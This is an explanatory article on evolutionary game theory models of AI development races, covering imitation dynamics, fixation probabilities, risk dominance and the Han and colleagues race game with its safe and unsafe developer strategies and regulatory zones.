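# Evolutionary game theory models of AI development races

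## How evolutionary game theory describes competing developers

Evolutionary game theory models of AI development races are mathematical models of developers who compete to build a valuable AI system and can work either carefully or carelessly. Careful work is slower and more expensive. Carelessness saves time, which matters when most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, but it risks a failure that wipes out the gains. The models follow a population of developers, which may represent companies, research teams or states. Now and then a developer compares its results with another's and tends to copy the more successful approach. Researchers use the models to work out when carelessness spreads, when this leaves developers worse off than they could have been, and which sanctions, rewards, agreements or rules would change the outcome.

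Biologists developed much of evolutionary game theory in the 1970s to explain contests between animals. Social scientists later used it to study how habits and norms spread among people, and researchers first applied it to AI races in 2019.

### Origins of the AI models

In that year, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, set out a research agenda funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. They found very few earlier attempts to model an AI race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had shown in a game-theoretic model why teams racing to be first would skimp on safety, but their model did not cover incentives or let teams revise their strategies over time. Models of climate negotiations and nuclear rivalry also existed, but Han and colleagues thought AI was different from both.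 Everyone shares the danger of a failed climate agreement, and nuclear powers are generally not at direct risk from their own arsenals, whereas a careless AI developer bears much of the risk itself. They proposed to build baseline models first, then add incentives that developers apply to one another, then incentives from an institution. In a first two-team model in the appendix, teams that always skipped safety took over across a wide range of settings when the prize was large.

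Researchers turned to modelling because they lacked data. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), whose *To regulate or not* turned the sketch into a full model, wrote that there is "no easy access to data describing this AI race" and that theory has to fill the gap. They cited the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's impact is hard to predict until it is well developed and widely adopted. The same lack of data means that nobody can calibrate the model. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, acknowledged that a regulator who wanted to apply the results would still need estimates of the risk and the gain from cutting corners, which are usually unavailable early in a technology's life. The results therefore show only what would follow from assumed values of the risk and the gain in speed.

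### Games and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. With two players and two strategies, a small table called the payoff matrix can show all of this. The numbers below come from a general example of cooperation in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006), with "cooperate" and "defect" renamed "careful" and "careless". Each entry is the payoff to the developer named at the left of the row.

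| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 4 | 1 |
| **Careless** | 3 | 2 |

Each developer does best by matching its rival. Being careful against a careful rival yields a payoff of 4 rather than 3, and being careless against a careless rival yields 2 rather than 1. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which each developer sticks to one strategy, one where both are careful and one where both are careless. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both developers would prefer the careful equilibrium, but a developer that doubts the other's intentions might still choose carelessness, which guarantees at least 2. Game theorists call a game with this structure a Stag Hunt.

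Swapping the 4 and the 3 turns the game into the Prisoner's Dilemma. Carelessness is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers end up with 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had been careful. The race game has its own payoffs, built from a prize, a speed advantage and a risk of disaster, but much of its behaviour resembles one of these two games.

### From choosing to copying

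Classical game theory studies what a rational player would choose when the other player is rational too and both know it. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that this soon leads to an endless regress, in which one player thinks about what the other thinks about the first. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price instead considered a population of animals, each with a fixed way of behaving, and treated the payoff as reproductive success. Successful behaviour then becomes more common without any animal reasoning about it.

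In the social version, payoff means ordinary success, such as profit, and behaviour spreads because people imitate those who do well. Modellers therefore study which strategy others will copy rather than what a rational player would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives several reasons why social scientists found this attractive. "Evolution" can mean change in beliefs and norms, the assumptions about people's rationality are often more believable, and the theory describes change over time, whereas classical theory mostly describes equilibria. Whether firms or states racing to build AI behave like imitators is contested.

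### One step of imitation

Each developer in a population of Z plays the game against every other and earns the average payoff. If Z is 100, 40 developers are careful, and the payoffs are those of the Stag Hunt above, then a careful developer meets 39 careful rivals and 60 careless ones and averages about 2.18. A careless developer averages about 2.40.

Now pick two developers at random. The first, with payoff f_A, compares itself with the second, whose payoff is f_B, and adopts the second's strategy with probability

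p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

Physicists call this expression the Fermi function. The selection intensity β sets how strongly a difference in payoff affects who copies whom, and the table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Payoff gap, f_B − f_A | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.48 | 0.27 | below 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |
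| 50 | 0.62 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

When the two earn the same, the first developer copies the second with probability one half. Copying is more likely when the second earns more, but at any finite β a developer may still copy one who earns less. Traulsen and colleagues compare β to an inverse temperature. At low β the population is "hot" and copying is mostly random, while at high β it is "cold" and nearly always moves towards the better payoff. In the example, where careless developers earn only 0.22 more, a careful developer at β = 0.1 copies a careless one with probability 0.506.

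Han and colleagues used β = 0.01 for the first calculations in their research agenda and β = 0.1 in *To regulate or not*. The effect of β depends on the size of the payoffs. In the race game, a large prize can make the payoffs of two strategies differ by tens of units, and at β = 0.1 a difference of 50 makes copying the higher-payoff strategy almost certain.

As β grows without limit, imitators always favour the strategy with the higher payoff, however small its advantage. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which builds on the same rule, identifies this limit with best-response dynamics, in which players switch to whatever does best against the current population. This is correct only for strategies already in use, because an imitator cannot copy a strategy that nobody plays, even if it would be the best response.

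### From one copy to a takeover

If developers only imitate one another, a population in which they all behave the same way changes only when one of them tries something new. Suppose one developer in a careless population starts being careful. Developers then copy one another until either everyone is careless again or everyone is careful. The probability that everyone adopts the new behavior is called the fixation probability, written ρ.

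The calculation is easier than it may look. Let k be the number of developers playing the new strategy A while the rest play the old strategy B. Each comparison moves k up by one, down by one, or not at all. A move in either direction requires a pair made up of one developer of each kind, so the odds of finding such a pair cancel out, and the ratio of the chance of a step down to the chance of a step up is

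r_k = e^(−β(P_A(k) − P_B(k))),

where P_A(k) and P_B(k) are the average payoffs of the two strategies when k developers play A. The chance of an eventual takeover is 0 when k = 0 and 1 when k = Z. In between, each further convert raises that chance by r_k times as much as the previous convert did. All these increments must add up to 1, which fixes the first of them, and the first is the quantity wanted:

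ρ = 1/(1 + r_1 + r_1r_2 + … + r_1r_2⋯r_(Z−1)).

If payoffs have no influence (β = 0), every r_k equals 1 and ρ is 1/Z. A new strategy used by one developer in 100 then has a 1% chance of spreading to all of them by luck. Selection favours a takeover when ρ is above this neutral value and opposes it when ρ is below.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma version with 100 developers and β = 0.1, a single careless developer takes over a careful population with a probability of about 9.7%, nearly ten times the 1% expected if neither strategy had an advantage, while a single careful developer takes over a careless population about four times in a million. Each comparison between developers only slightly favours the careless one, with a payoff gap of about 1, but this bias accumulates over the many comparisons it takes for one strategy to spread through the population.

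*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, applied this approach to repeated games between players who always defect and players who use tit-for-tat, who cooperate first and then repeat the other's last move. In an infinite population of defectors, a tiny minority of tit-for-tat players always dies out. The paper showed that in a finite population, a single tit-for-tat player can have a better chance of taking over than it would if its strategy had no effect on fitness. Its chances are best in populations of intermediate size, because helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage in very small populations and selection against a rare strategy is too strong in very large ones. The finding matters for AI races because one of the strategies in the race game works much like tit-for-tat.

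### Rare experiments and the long run

Developers in these models sometimes change strategy spontaneously, so a strategy that has taken over the population can later be replaced. Modellers call these changes mutations, as in biology, and usually assume they are so rare that each mutant strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The whole population therefore plays a single strategy almost all the time.

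Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this assumption simplifies the problem. With three strategies and 100 developers there are 5,151 possible mixtures, but the analysis needs only the three uniform populations and the jumps between them. The probability of a jump from "all play i" to "all play j" is the probability that a developer tries j multiplied by the probability that j then takes over. The result is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each uniform state.

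If developers try two strategies equally often, the share of time the population spends at "all careful" is the fixation probability of care divided by the sum of the fixation probabilities of care and carelessness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the population is careless 99.996% of the time. At β = 0.01 the figure drops to about 73%, so the choice of β can greatly affect the result.

When mutation is rare, a reported carelessness frequency of 73% in an AI race paper means that all developers are careless 73% of the time and none are careless for nearly all the rest. It does not mean that 73 in 100 developers are careless on a given day.

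A weakness of the method is that its results can depend heavily on population size and on how readily players of each strategy experiment. Fudenberg and Imhof analyzed a game with three strategies, each the best reply to itself, under a slightly different rule of imitation. With 10 players, the population spent 72% of its time at the first strategy. With 50, it spent 92% at the third. When they made players of the second strategy a hundred times less likely to experiment than the others, the population of 10 went from spending 6% of its time at that strategy to 87%. The race model of Han and colleagues assumes that every switch is equally likely to be tried. If careful developers were more reluctant to try carelessness than careless developers were to try care, the reported frequencies would overstate how often developers are careless.

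In some games, whichever strategy is rare does well, so the two strategies tend to coexist. Traulsen and Hauert note that the time for one strategy to take over in these games grows exponentially with population size. In a large population a takeover practically never happens, and a model that considers only uniform populations would be accurate only if mutations were unrealistically rare.

### Risk dominance

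Often a modeller wants only to know which of two strategies has the upper hand. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if a single A player is more likely to take over a population of B players than the other way round. For a large population the test is short:

π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB,

where π_AB is the payoff of an A player who meets a B player, and so on. Put differently, A must do better on average against a rival who is equally likely to play either strategy. Traulsen and Hauert show that under the Fermi rule the test holds for any selection intensity above zero. It is the source of most of the formulas that the AI papers offer for when carelessness spreads.

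The Stag Hunt above is exactly on the boundary, since 4 + 1 = 3 + 2. The results below come from changing one payoff at a time, with 100 developers and β = 0.1.

| Version of the game | Careful total | Careless total | Time spent all careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 5 | 45% |
| Two careful developers earn 5 each, not 4 | 6 | 5 | 99% |
| A careful developer facing a careless one earns 0, not 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.5% |

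The last row shows the problem that motivates most of this literature. Mutual care still yields twice the payoff of mutual carelessness (4 against 2), and nobody in a careful population gains by cutting corners. Yet carelessness prevails, because a lone careful developer does so badly that care rarely begins to spread. The models compute separately which behavior is best for the group and which spreads by copying.

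The results also tend to change abruptly, as the jump from 0.5% to 99% shows. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities grows exponentially with β, the number of developers and the margin in the test, so in a population of 100, a small advantage leads to near-total dominance.

With few developers the short test can mislead. For a population of size Z the exact condition, rearranged from the one Traulsen and Hauert derive, is

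(Z − 2)π_AA + Zπ_AB > Zπ_BA + (Z − 2)π_BB.

The difference arises because a developer never plays against itself. In the middle row of the table, care wins easily among 100 developers. By the same condition, it also wins among seven or more, ties with carelessness at six, and loses among five or fewer. With only two developers the condition reduces to π_AB > π_BA, so the outcome depends only on which one gets the higher payoff when a careful developer meets a careless one. This matters in practice because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems.

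### Infinite populations

When the population is very large, chance averages out and a single equation can replace the random process. This is the replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i(π_i − π̄),

in which x_i is the fraction of the population playing strategy i, π_i is what that strategy currently earns, and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy that earns more than the average grows, and one that earns less shrinks. In the original Stag Hunt with 40% careful developers, care earns 2.2 and the average is 2.32, so care declines. Traulsen and colleagues obtained the equation from the copying rule by letting the population grow without limit and keeping selection weak.

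With two strategies the equation allows few patterns. One strategy may beat the other at every mixture, as carelessness does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two may settle into a stable mixture. Or, as in the Stag Hunt, each may do better once it is common enough, and then the starting point decides everything. The threshold for care is

x* = (π_BB − π_AB)/(π_AA − π_AB − π_BA + π_BB),

with A for careful and B for careless. It comes to one half in the original game, one third when mutual care pays 5, and two thirds when the lone careful developer earns nothing. Care is risk-dominant, in a large population, exactly when its threshold lies below one half.

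A population that starts above the threshold becomes entirely careful and stays that way, because nothing in the equation can move it back across. The finite model adds chance events that do move it across, and so can estimate how long each state lasts. Neither version, as described so far, accounts for who is connected to whom. When developers copy only certain others, formulas are hard to find, and Han notes that researchers then use computer simulations.

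## The basic race game

Much of the later work on AI races builds on a game that Han and colleagues set out in *To regulate or not*, whose final version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. Two developers compete to be first to dominate a field of application, which can be narrow. In The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, members of the same team wrote that there are hundreds of AI races. Some lead towards marketing tools and others towards military systems. Expert forecasts of how soon AI will reach such goals differ widely between fields, so the team made the length of the race a parameter.

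### The rules

In every round, each developer takes one of two actions. SAFE means following safety precautions, which costs c and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE means skipping them, which costs nothing and moves the developer forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer that always plays SAFE needs W rounds to finish, and one that always plays UNSAFE needs only W/s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
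|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of safety precautions per round | 1 |
| b | Market benefit per round, for both developers together | 4 |
| s | Speed of UNSAFE development (SAFE has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| W | Rounds that an always-safe developer needs | 100 |
| p_r | Probability of a setback for an always-unsafe developer | 0.6 |
| p_fo | Chance per round that others discover UNSAFE conduct | 0 |

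The market for developers' intermediate products is worth b in each round, and they divide it in proportion to their speed, so an UNSAFE developer with a speed of 1.5 gets 60% of the market when competing with a SAFE one. Whoever finishes first also collects a prize B, which is far larger than b. Developers who finish together split B.

A developer that skips precautions risks a setback, in which it loses everything it has gained in the race, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p_r for a developer that is UNSAFE in every round, and half of p_r for one that is UNSAFE in half the rounds. This probability applies to the race as a whole, so being UNSAFE throughout is no riskier in a longer race.

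In each round, an UNSAFE developer also has a probability p_fo of being caught skipping precautions. If it is caught, nobody uses its product and it earns nothing in that round, while a rival that escapes detection earns all of b. Detection does not slow the developer down or stop it from winning the prize.

### Payoffs in one round

These rules give the following payoffs to the developer named at the left of each row.

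| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo b − c |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 |

Two SAFE developers each get half the market and pay c for their precautions. A SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one also pays c. If the UNSAFE developer escapes detection, it gets the larger share of the market, sb/(s + 1), and the SAFE developer gets the remaining b/(s + 1). If the UNSAFE developer is caught, the SAFE developer gets the whole market. When both are UNSAFE, each earns b/2 if neither is caught and b if only the other is caught. Each developer's expected payoff is then (1 − p_fo)[(1 − p_fo)b/2 + p_fo b], which simplifies to the entry in the table.

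With the values of c, b and s above, the payoffs are as follows.

| Own action and rival's action | No detection (p_fo = 0) | Detection half the time (p_fo = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE against SAFE | 1 | 1 |
| SAFE against UNSAFE | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE against SAFE | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| UNSAFE against UNSAFE | 2 | 1.5 |

Without detection, UNSAFE gives a developer a higher payoff than SAFE whatever the rival does. Two UNSAFE developers earn 2 each and two SAFE developers earn 1 each, so UNSAFE is better for the pair as well as for the individual. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, and Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) point out in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that it is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Any conflict between private and common interest has to come from the setback, which the one-round payoffs leave out.

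Detection changes which action is best in the one-round game. Whatever its rival does, a developer does better with UNSAFE when p_fo is below about 0.43 and with SAFE when p_fo is above about 0.58. When p_fo is 0.5, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

The same reasoning extends to more than two developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used the general form to run races between language models. If k of N companies play SAFE, their combined speed is D = k + s(N − k). Each SAFE company earns b/D − c and each UNSAFE one earns sb/D. The paper kept b at 4 for every group size, which makes safety very expensive in large groups. In a race of five companies, each would lose 0.2 per round if all played SAFE and earn 0.8 if all played UNSAFE.

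### Payoffs over a whole race

In the simplest version of the race, a developer plays the same action in every round, either SAFE (the "always safe" strategy, AS) or UNSAFE ("always unsafe", AU). Han and colleagues express the result of a race as an average payoff per round, and this choice affects which strategy wins in short races. In the table below, π_SU is the one-round payoff of a SAFE developer against an UNSAFE one, and the other symbols follow the same pattern.

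| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU) |

When two AS developers meet, they finish together after W rounds and split the prize B equally. Each therefore earns B/(2W) per round from the prize, plus its market income minus the cost of precautions.

An AS developer that meets an AU developer always loses the race. It never sees the prize and has only its one-round payoff, π_SU.

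The AU developer in that race finishes after W/s rounds and takes all of B, which averages sB/W per round. It also earns market income π_US each round. A setback would wipe out both, so their sum is multiplied by 1 − p_r, the probability of avoiding one.

Two AU developers also finish after W/s rounds, but they tie and split the prize. Each earns an average of sB/(2W) + π_UU per round and faces the same risk of losing its entire payoff.

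### A worked example

With the values in the first table, no detection and a 60% risk of a setback, two AS developers each receive 10,000/200 = 50 per round from the prize and 1 from the market, a total of 51. An AS developer facing an AU rival gets 0.6. The AU rival would average 150 from the prize and 2.4 from the market without a setback, but the risk reduces its expected payoff to 40% of 152.4, or about 61. Two AU developers would each average 75 + 2 = 77 without a setback, which the risk reduces to about 31.

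| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **AU** | 61 | 31 |

Switching from AS to AU raises a developer's payoff from 51 to 61 against an AS rival, and from 0.6 to 31 against an AU rival. Over the whole race, the game has therefore become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer gains by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with 31 when they could have had 51 by both being safe.

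Without the setback, two AU developers would earn 77 each and would do no better by both playing AS. Fernández Domingos and Han found the same pattern in their version, which has a prize of 100, lasts nine rounds on average and adds up payoffs instead of averaging them. Two AS players expect 59 each, and two AU players expect 68 each before any setback. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome when the risk for an always-unsafe player exceeds about 13%. Whether there is a dilemma therefore depends on the size of the risk. In short races, the boundaries between the compliance, dilemma and innovation zones also depend on the speed advantage.

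The main disadvantage of taking precautions in this example is losing the race, and the direct cost of safety hardly matters. If a government paid for all precautions, so that c fell to zero, the two AS entries would rise only to 52 and 1.6, and AU would still be the better choice against either rival.

The results depend heavily on a less obvious assumption, that nobody gets the prize if an AU developer beats an AS rival and then suffers a setback. The AS developer is left with 0.6 even though its rival fails in 60% of races. Suppose instead that the AS developer could finish and collect B whenever the AU developer failed. It would then average about 60 per round. Switching to AU would bring it only about 49, even if a sole survivor took the whole prize. AS would be the better reply to AU, while AU would still be the better reply to AS, so the two strategies would tend to coexist. The original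 assumption is reasonable for an accident that discredits the technology or closes the market to everyone, but it is harder to defend for a failure that ruins one company and leaves its competitors free to continue.

### A developer that reacts to its rival

Han and colleagues added a third strategy, conditionally safe (CS), which is the race version of tit-for-tat. A CS developer plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. They included CS because observers had reported countries and companies cutting corners to avoid falling behind.

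Companies have since written similar reasoning into their own policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". CS is a crude version of these policies, because a CS developer abandons its precautions one round after its rival does. OpenAI, for instance, promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to check that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

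Against AS or another CS developer, a CS developer is safe in every round and earns 51, the same as an AS developer. Against AU, it falls half a step behind in the first round. It then matches its rival's speed but never catches up, so the AU developer still takes the whole prize. The CS developer earns 0.6 in the first round and 2 in every later one, an average of just under 2. Its retaliation reduces the AU developer's payoff only slightly, from 60.96 to 60.80. Copying the rival has more effect in long races, where market income matters more than the prize.

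Han and colleagues do not reduce the payoff of CS against AU for setback risk, which is odd because the CS developer is UNSAFE in all but one round and so, by the stated rule, should face nearly the full risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), offers a likely explanation. It ties the risk to the precautions that the winning team or teams skipped, so a CS developer that loses by half a step would be exempt. Fernández Domingos and Han later made this explicit by exposing only winners and tied players to the setback. In the worked example, applying the risk to CS would cut its payoff from about 2.0 to 0.8, which is trivial next to a prize worth 150 per round. The reduction would matter far more in a long race, where such small sums make up most of a developer's earnings.

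The rule is also strange to apply to safety, because a company that skips its tests is no less likely to have an accident when a competitor finishes first.

### What the game holds fixed

Safety costs every developer in the basic game the same amount, and skipping it brings each the same gain in speed and the same risk, so a rich laboratory and a small start-up differ only in strategy. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) keeps the prize of 10,000 and the market benefit of 4 but studies developers in unequal positions.

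A developer also has only two actions. It cannot do half of the safety work in a round, or spend extra on precautions that lower the risk without slowing it down. The speed advantage always comes with the risk, and safety work doesn't become faster or less expensive as the race goes on.

The risk is a known constant, and every payoff includes its average effect. An AU developer that races against AS ends up with either 152.4 or nothing, but others decide whether to copy it based on its average payoff of 61. This assumption is accurate only if developers have seen enough races to know how often setbacks happen. In a young industry that has not yet had a setback, careless developers would look two and a half times as successful as they do in the model, and others would be more tempted to copy them.

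Accidents do not change the length of the race either. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery of unsafe conduct or a loss of public trust in AI could delay everyone. They also note that a goal such as artificial general intelligence might require the results of several races, each with its own timescale. In their 2021 paper, the race continues after each round with probability ω, so it lasts W = 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, but ω does not depend on how anyone behaves.

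Finally, the game gives payoffs only to developers and leaves out users and the general public. In the basic version, a setback harms the developer that caused it, though the team also analysed setbacks that spread to the other racers. The payoffs of 51 for two AS developers and 31 for two AU developers therefore measure only how well the racers do, and would be the same even if a disaster killed bystanders.

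## Short races: when careless development wins and when that is harmful

The worked example, in which two AS developers earn 51 each and two AU developers earn 31 each, describes a short race. The prize is worth B/W = 100 per round, while the whole market for intermediate products is worth only 4. With a gap this large, market income and the cost of precautions barely affect who does better. Leaving them out gives two short formulas, one for the risk above which safe conduct is better for the developers as a group and one for the risk above which it spreads by imitation.

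### Two thresholds

With only the prize counted, two AS developers average B/(2W) each per round, and two AU developers average s(1 − p_r) times as much. The group is therefore better off being safe when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the group threshold. With a speed advantage of 1.5 it is 0.33.

Han and colleagues test for risk dominance to find out which strategy spreads. The test compares each strategy's average payoff against a rival equally likely to be AS or AU. The table gives the payoffs as multiples of B/(2W), the prize income of an AS developer that ties with another AS developer.

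| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **AU** | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) | 3s(1 − p_r) |

Safe conduct spreads when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

This is the copying threshold, which equals 0.78 when s = 1.5. The 3 appears because an AU developer wins the whole prize against an AS rival and half against another AU developer, whereas an AS developer wins half only when its rival is also safe. A CS developer loses the prize to an AU rival just as an AS developer does, so reciprocity does not change the threshold.

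The approximation is good. Restoring market income and safety costs to the worked example moves the group threshold only to 0.34 and leaves the copying threshold at 0.78. Even in a race ten times as long, with W = 1,000, the group threshold is 0.37 and the copying threshold is 0.75.

The detection probability p_fo appears in neither formula, because detection affects only market income. Even if others caught every AU developer in every round of the worked example, the copying threshold would fall by less than two percentage points, to 0.76. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which a developer who is caught earns nothing from the market for many further rounds, but it made no difference in short races. A penalty can matter in these races only if it affects the prize or the speed of development.

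### The three zones

The thresholds divide short races into three zones. The innovation zone lies below the group threshold, where carelessness spreads and developers are better off for it. The compliance zone lies above the copying threshold, where safe conduct spreads and is the better outcome. In the dilemma zone between the two thresholds, developers would earn more if all were safe, but carelessness spreads through imitation.

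The next table follows the worked example through the zones. If every developer were safe, each would earn 51 at any level of risk.

| Risk of a setback | Zone | What spreads | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | UNSAFE | 69 |
| 30% | Innovation | UNSAFE | 54 |
| 60% | Dilemma | UNSAFE | 31 |
| 77% | Dilemma | UNSAFE | 18 |
| 79% | Compliance | SAFE | 51 |

Developers' payoffs fall steadily as the risk rises, then nearly triple at the copying threshold, where the risk is high enough to make carelessness unattractive to copy. Developers are therefore better off with a technology that ruins 79% of careless projects than with one that ruins 77%. With 100 developers, β = 0.1 and only AS and AU to choose from, the whole population plays AS about 0.01% of the time at a risk of 77% and almost all of the time at 79%. Weaker selection makes this change more gradual but does not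 move the threshold, although the threshold is higher when there are only a few developers.

Han and colleagues ran the model with all three strategies at risks of 60% and 90%. AU dominated at 60%, and AS and CS dominated at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han later ran an experiment with human players at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, one in each zone.

Han and colleagues conclude from these results that only the dilemma zone needs regulation. In the compliance zone, a safety rule would require what developers already do. In the innovation zone, it would cut their average payoff from 69 to 51 at a risk of 10%. They do see some use for encouragement in both zones before developers have settled on the more profitable conduct, but in the innovation zone that would mean encouraging risk-taking.

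This makes rewards and punishments much harder to apply correctly in the race than in usual models of cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games, as Han, Santos and colleagues find in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*. A regulator who promotes cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma at least has the right aim, but in a short race the same sanction can help or harm depending on p_r and s.

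The team gave simpler advice to the public in The Conversation, where they wrote that it would make sense to regulate "AI sprints" and that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate. The model supports this only for sprints in the dilemma zone. According to the paper, short races with a low risk of setbacks should not be regulated.

### Different problems within the dilemma zone

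The dilemma zone contains two different games, which call for different interventions. A developer with a safe rival gains by switching to UNSAFE only if 2s(1 − p_r) is greater than 1. With s = 1.5, the risk p_r must be below about 67%. Between 33% and 67%, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Any safe population is then always vulnerable to developers who cut corners, so a regulator would have to keep up the pressure indefinitely.

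When the risk is between 67% and 78%, the race is a Stag Hunt, in which an industry would tend to stay safe once all developers were safe, but has trouble reaching that point. At a risk of 70%, the replicator equation predicts that safe conduct will spread if more than 81% of developers are already safe and decline if fewer are. A temporary measure that raised the share above 81% could then end, because safe conduct would continue to spread without it.

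The compliance zone has a milder version of the same difficulty. At a risk of 90%, the tipping point is 17%, so an entirely careless population stays careless unless more than that share of developers happen to try being safe. Universal carelessness remains a Nash equilibrium in the worked example until the risk reaches about 99%, because a lone safe developer wins nothing. The finite-population model predicts compliance because it lets chance experiments continue for as long as it takes, but a real race may end before enough developers have tried being safe.

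### Speed and the winner's share

The dilemma zone is 2/(3s) wide, so it is widest when the speed advantage is smallest. If carelessness made a developer only 1% faster, it would spread at any risk up to 67% but would be better for the group only at risks below 1%. At s = 3, the dilemma zone runs only from 67% to 89%. A larger speed advantage extends the range of risks at which carelessness spreads, but it extends the innovation zone more.

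Such a small lead can matter so much because the whole prize goes to the winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, and notes that AI may instead support several products side by side, with open and proprietary models serving different customers. Han and colleagues do not give the runner-up a share of the prize, but their method is easy to extend. If the runner-up keeps a fraction q of the prize whatever happens to the winner, safe conduct spreads when

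p_r > 1 − (1 + 2q)/(s(3 − 2q)).

At s = 1.5, giving the runner-up a quarter of the prize lowers the copying threshold from 78% to 60%. Splitting the prize equally, regardless of who finishes first, lowers it to 33% and eliminates the dilemma zone. For a regulator, how much an industry's rewards depend on being first may therefore matter as much as the speed gained by skipping precautions.

### Races with more than two developers

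Han and colleagues also studied races among N developers drawn at random from the population. The group threshold stays the same, because developers who finish together split the prize N ways whether they were all safe or all careless.

The copying threshold rises. With N players, the test for risk dominance adds up a strategy's payoffs over every possible make-up of the group, giving each the same weight. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only when all the others are safe too, and that share is 1/N. A careless developer splits the prize only with other careless developers. Its share is the whole prize if it is the only one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N if all are careless. These shares add up to H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Including speed and risk, safe conduct spreads when 1/N > s(1 − p_r)H_N, or

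p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

For N = 2 this is the earlier formula, since 2 × 1.5 = 3. The results for s = 1.5 are as follows.

| Developers in the race | Safe conduct is better for the group above | Safe conduct spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

In a race among five developers, safe conduct spreads only if carelessness would ruin a developer more than 94% of the time. A larger group is more likely to include at least one always-unsafe (AU) developer, and one is enough to take the prize from everyone who is safe. Each developer's reward when all are safe also shrinks, because more developers share it. As the race grows, the compliance zone becomes very narrow. Han and colleagues write that it disappears, but strictly this happens only in the limit.

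Other models, which do not rely on imitation, give partly similar results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In *The AGI race and existential risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if one of them succeeds.

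Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about additional competitors. In that model, players choose how far to take an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it crosses an unknown limit. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes the outcome less reckless. The dilemma zone therefore does not grow with N in all technology races. One clear difference between the models is that a developer in the race game can lose only what it has earned in the race, while Polborn's players risk their survival.

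### Setbacks that also hit rivals

Han and colleagues also considered a version in which an AU developer's setback harms its safe rival, which loses a fraction γ of its payoff. At γ = 0 only the AU developer is harmed, and at γ = 1 the rival loses its entire payoff too.

In short races, a shared setback changes almost nothing, because a safe developer that loses to a careless one already earns very little. In the worked example it earns 0.6 per round. A fully shared setback with a probability of 60% would reduce this to 0.24, a negligible change when prize incomes are 50 or more. Both thresholds stay where they were, and the same is true with N developers.

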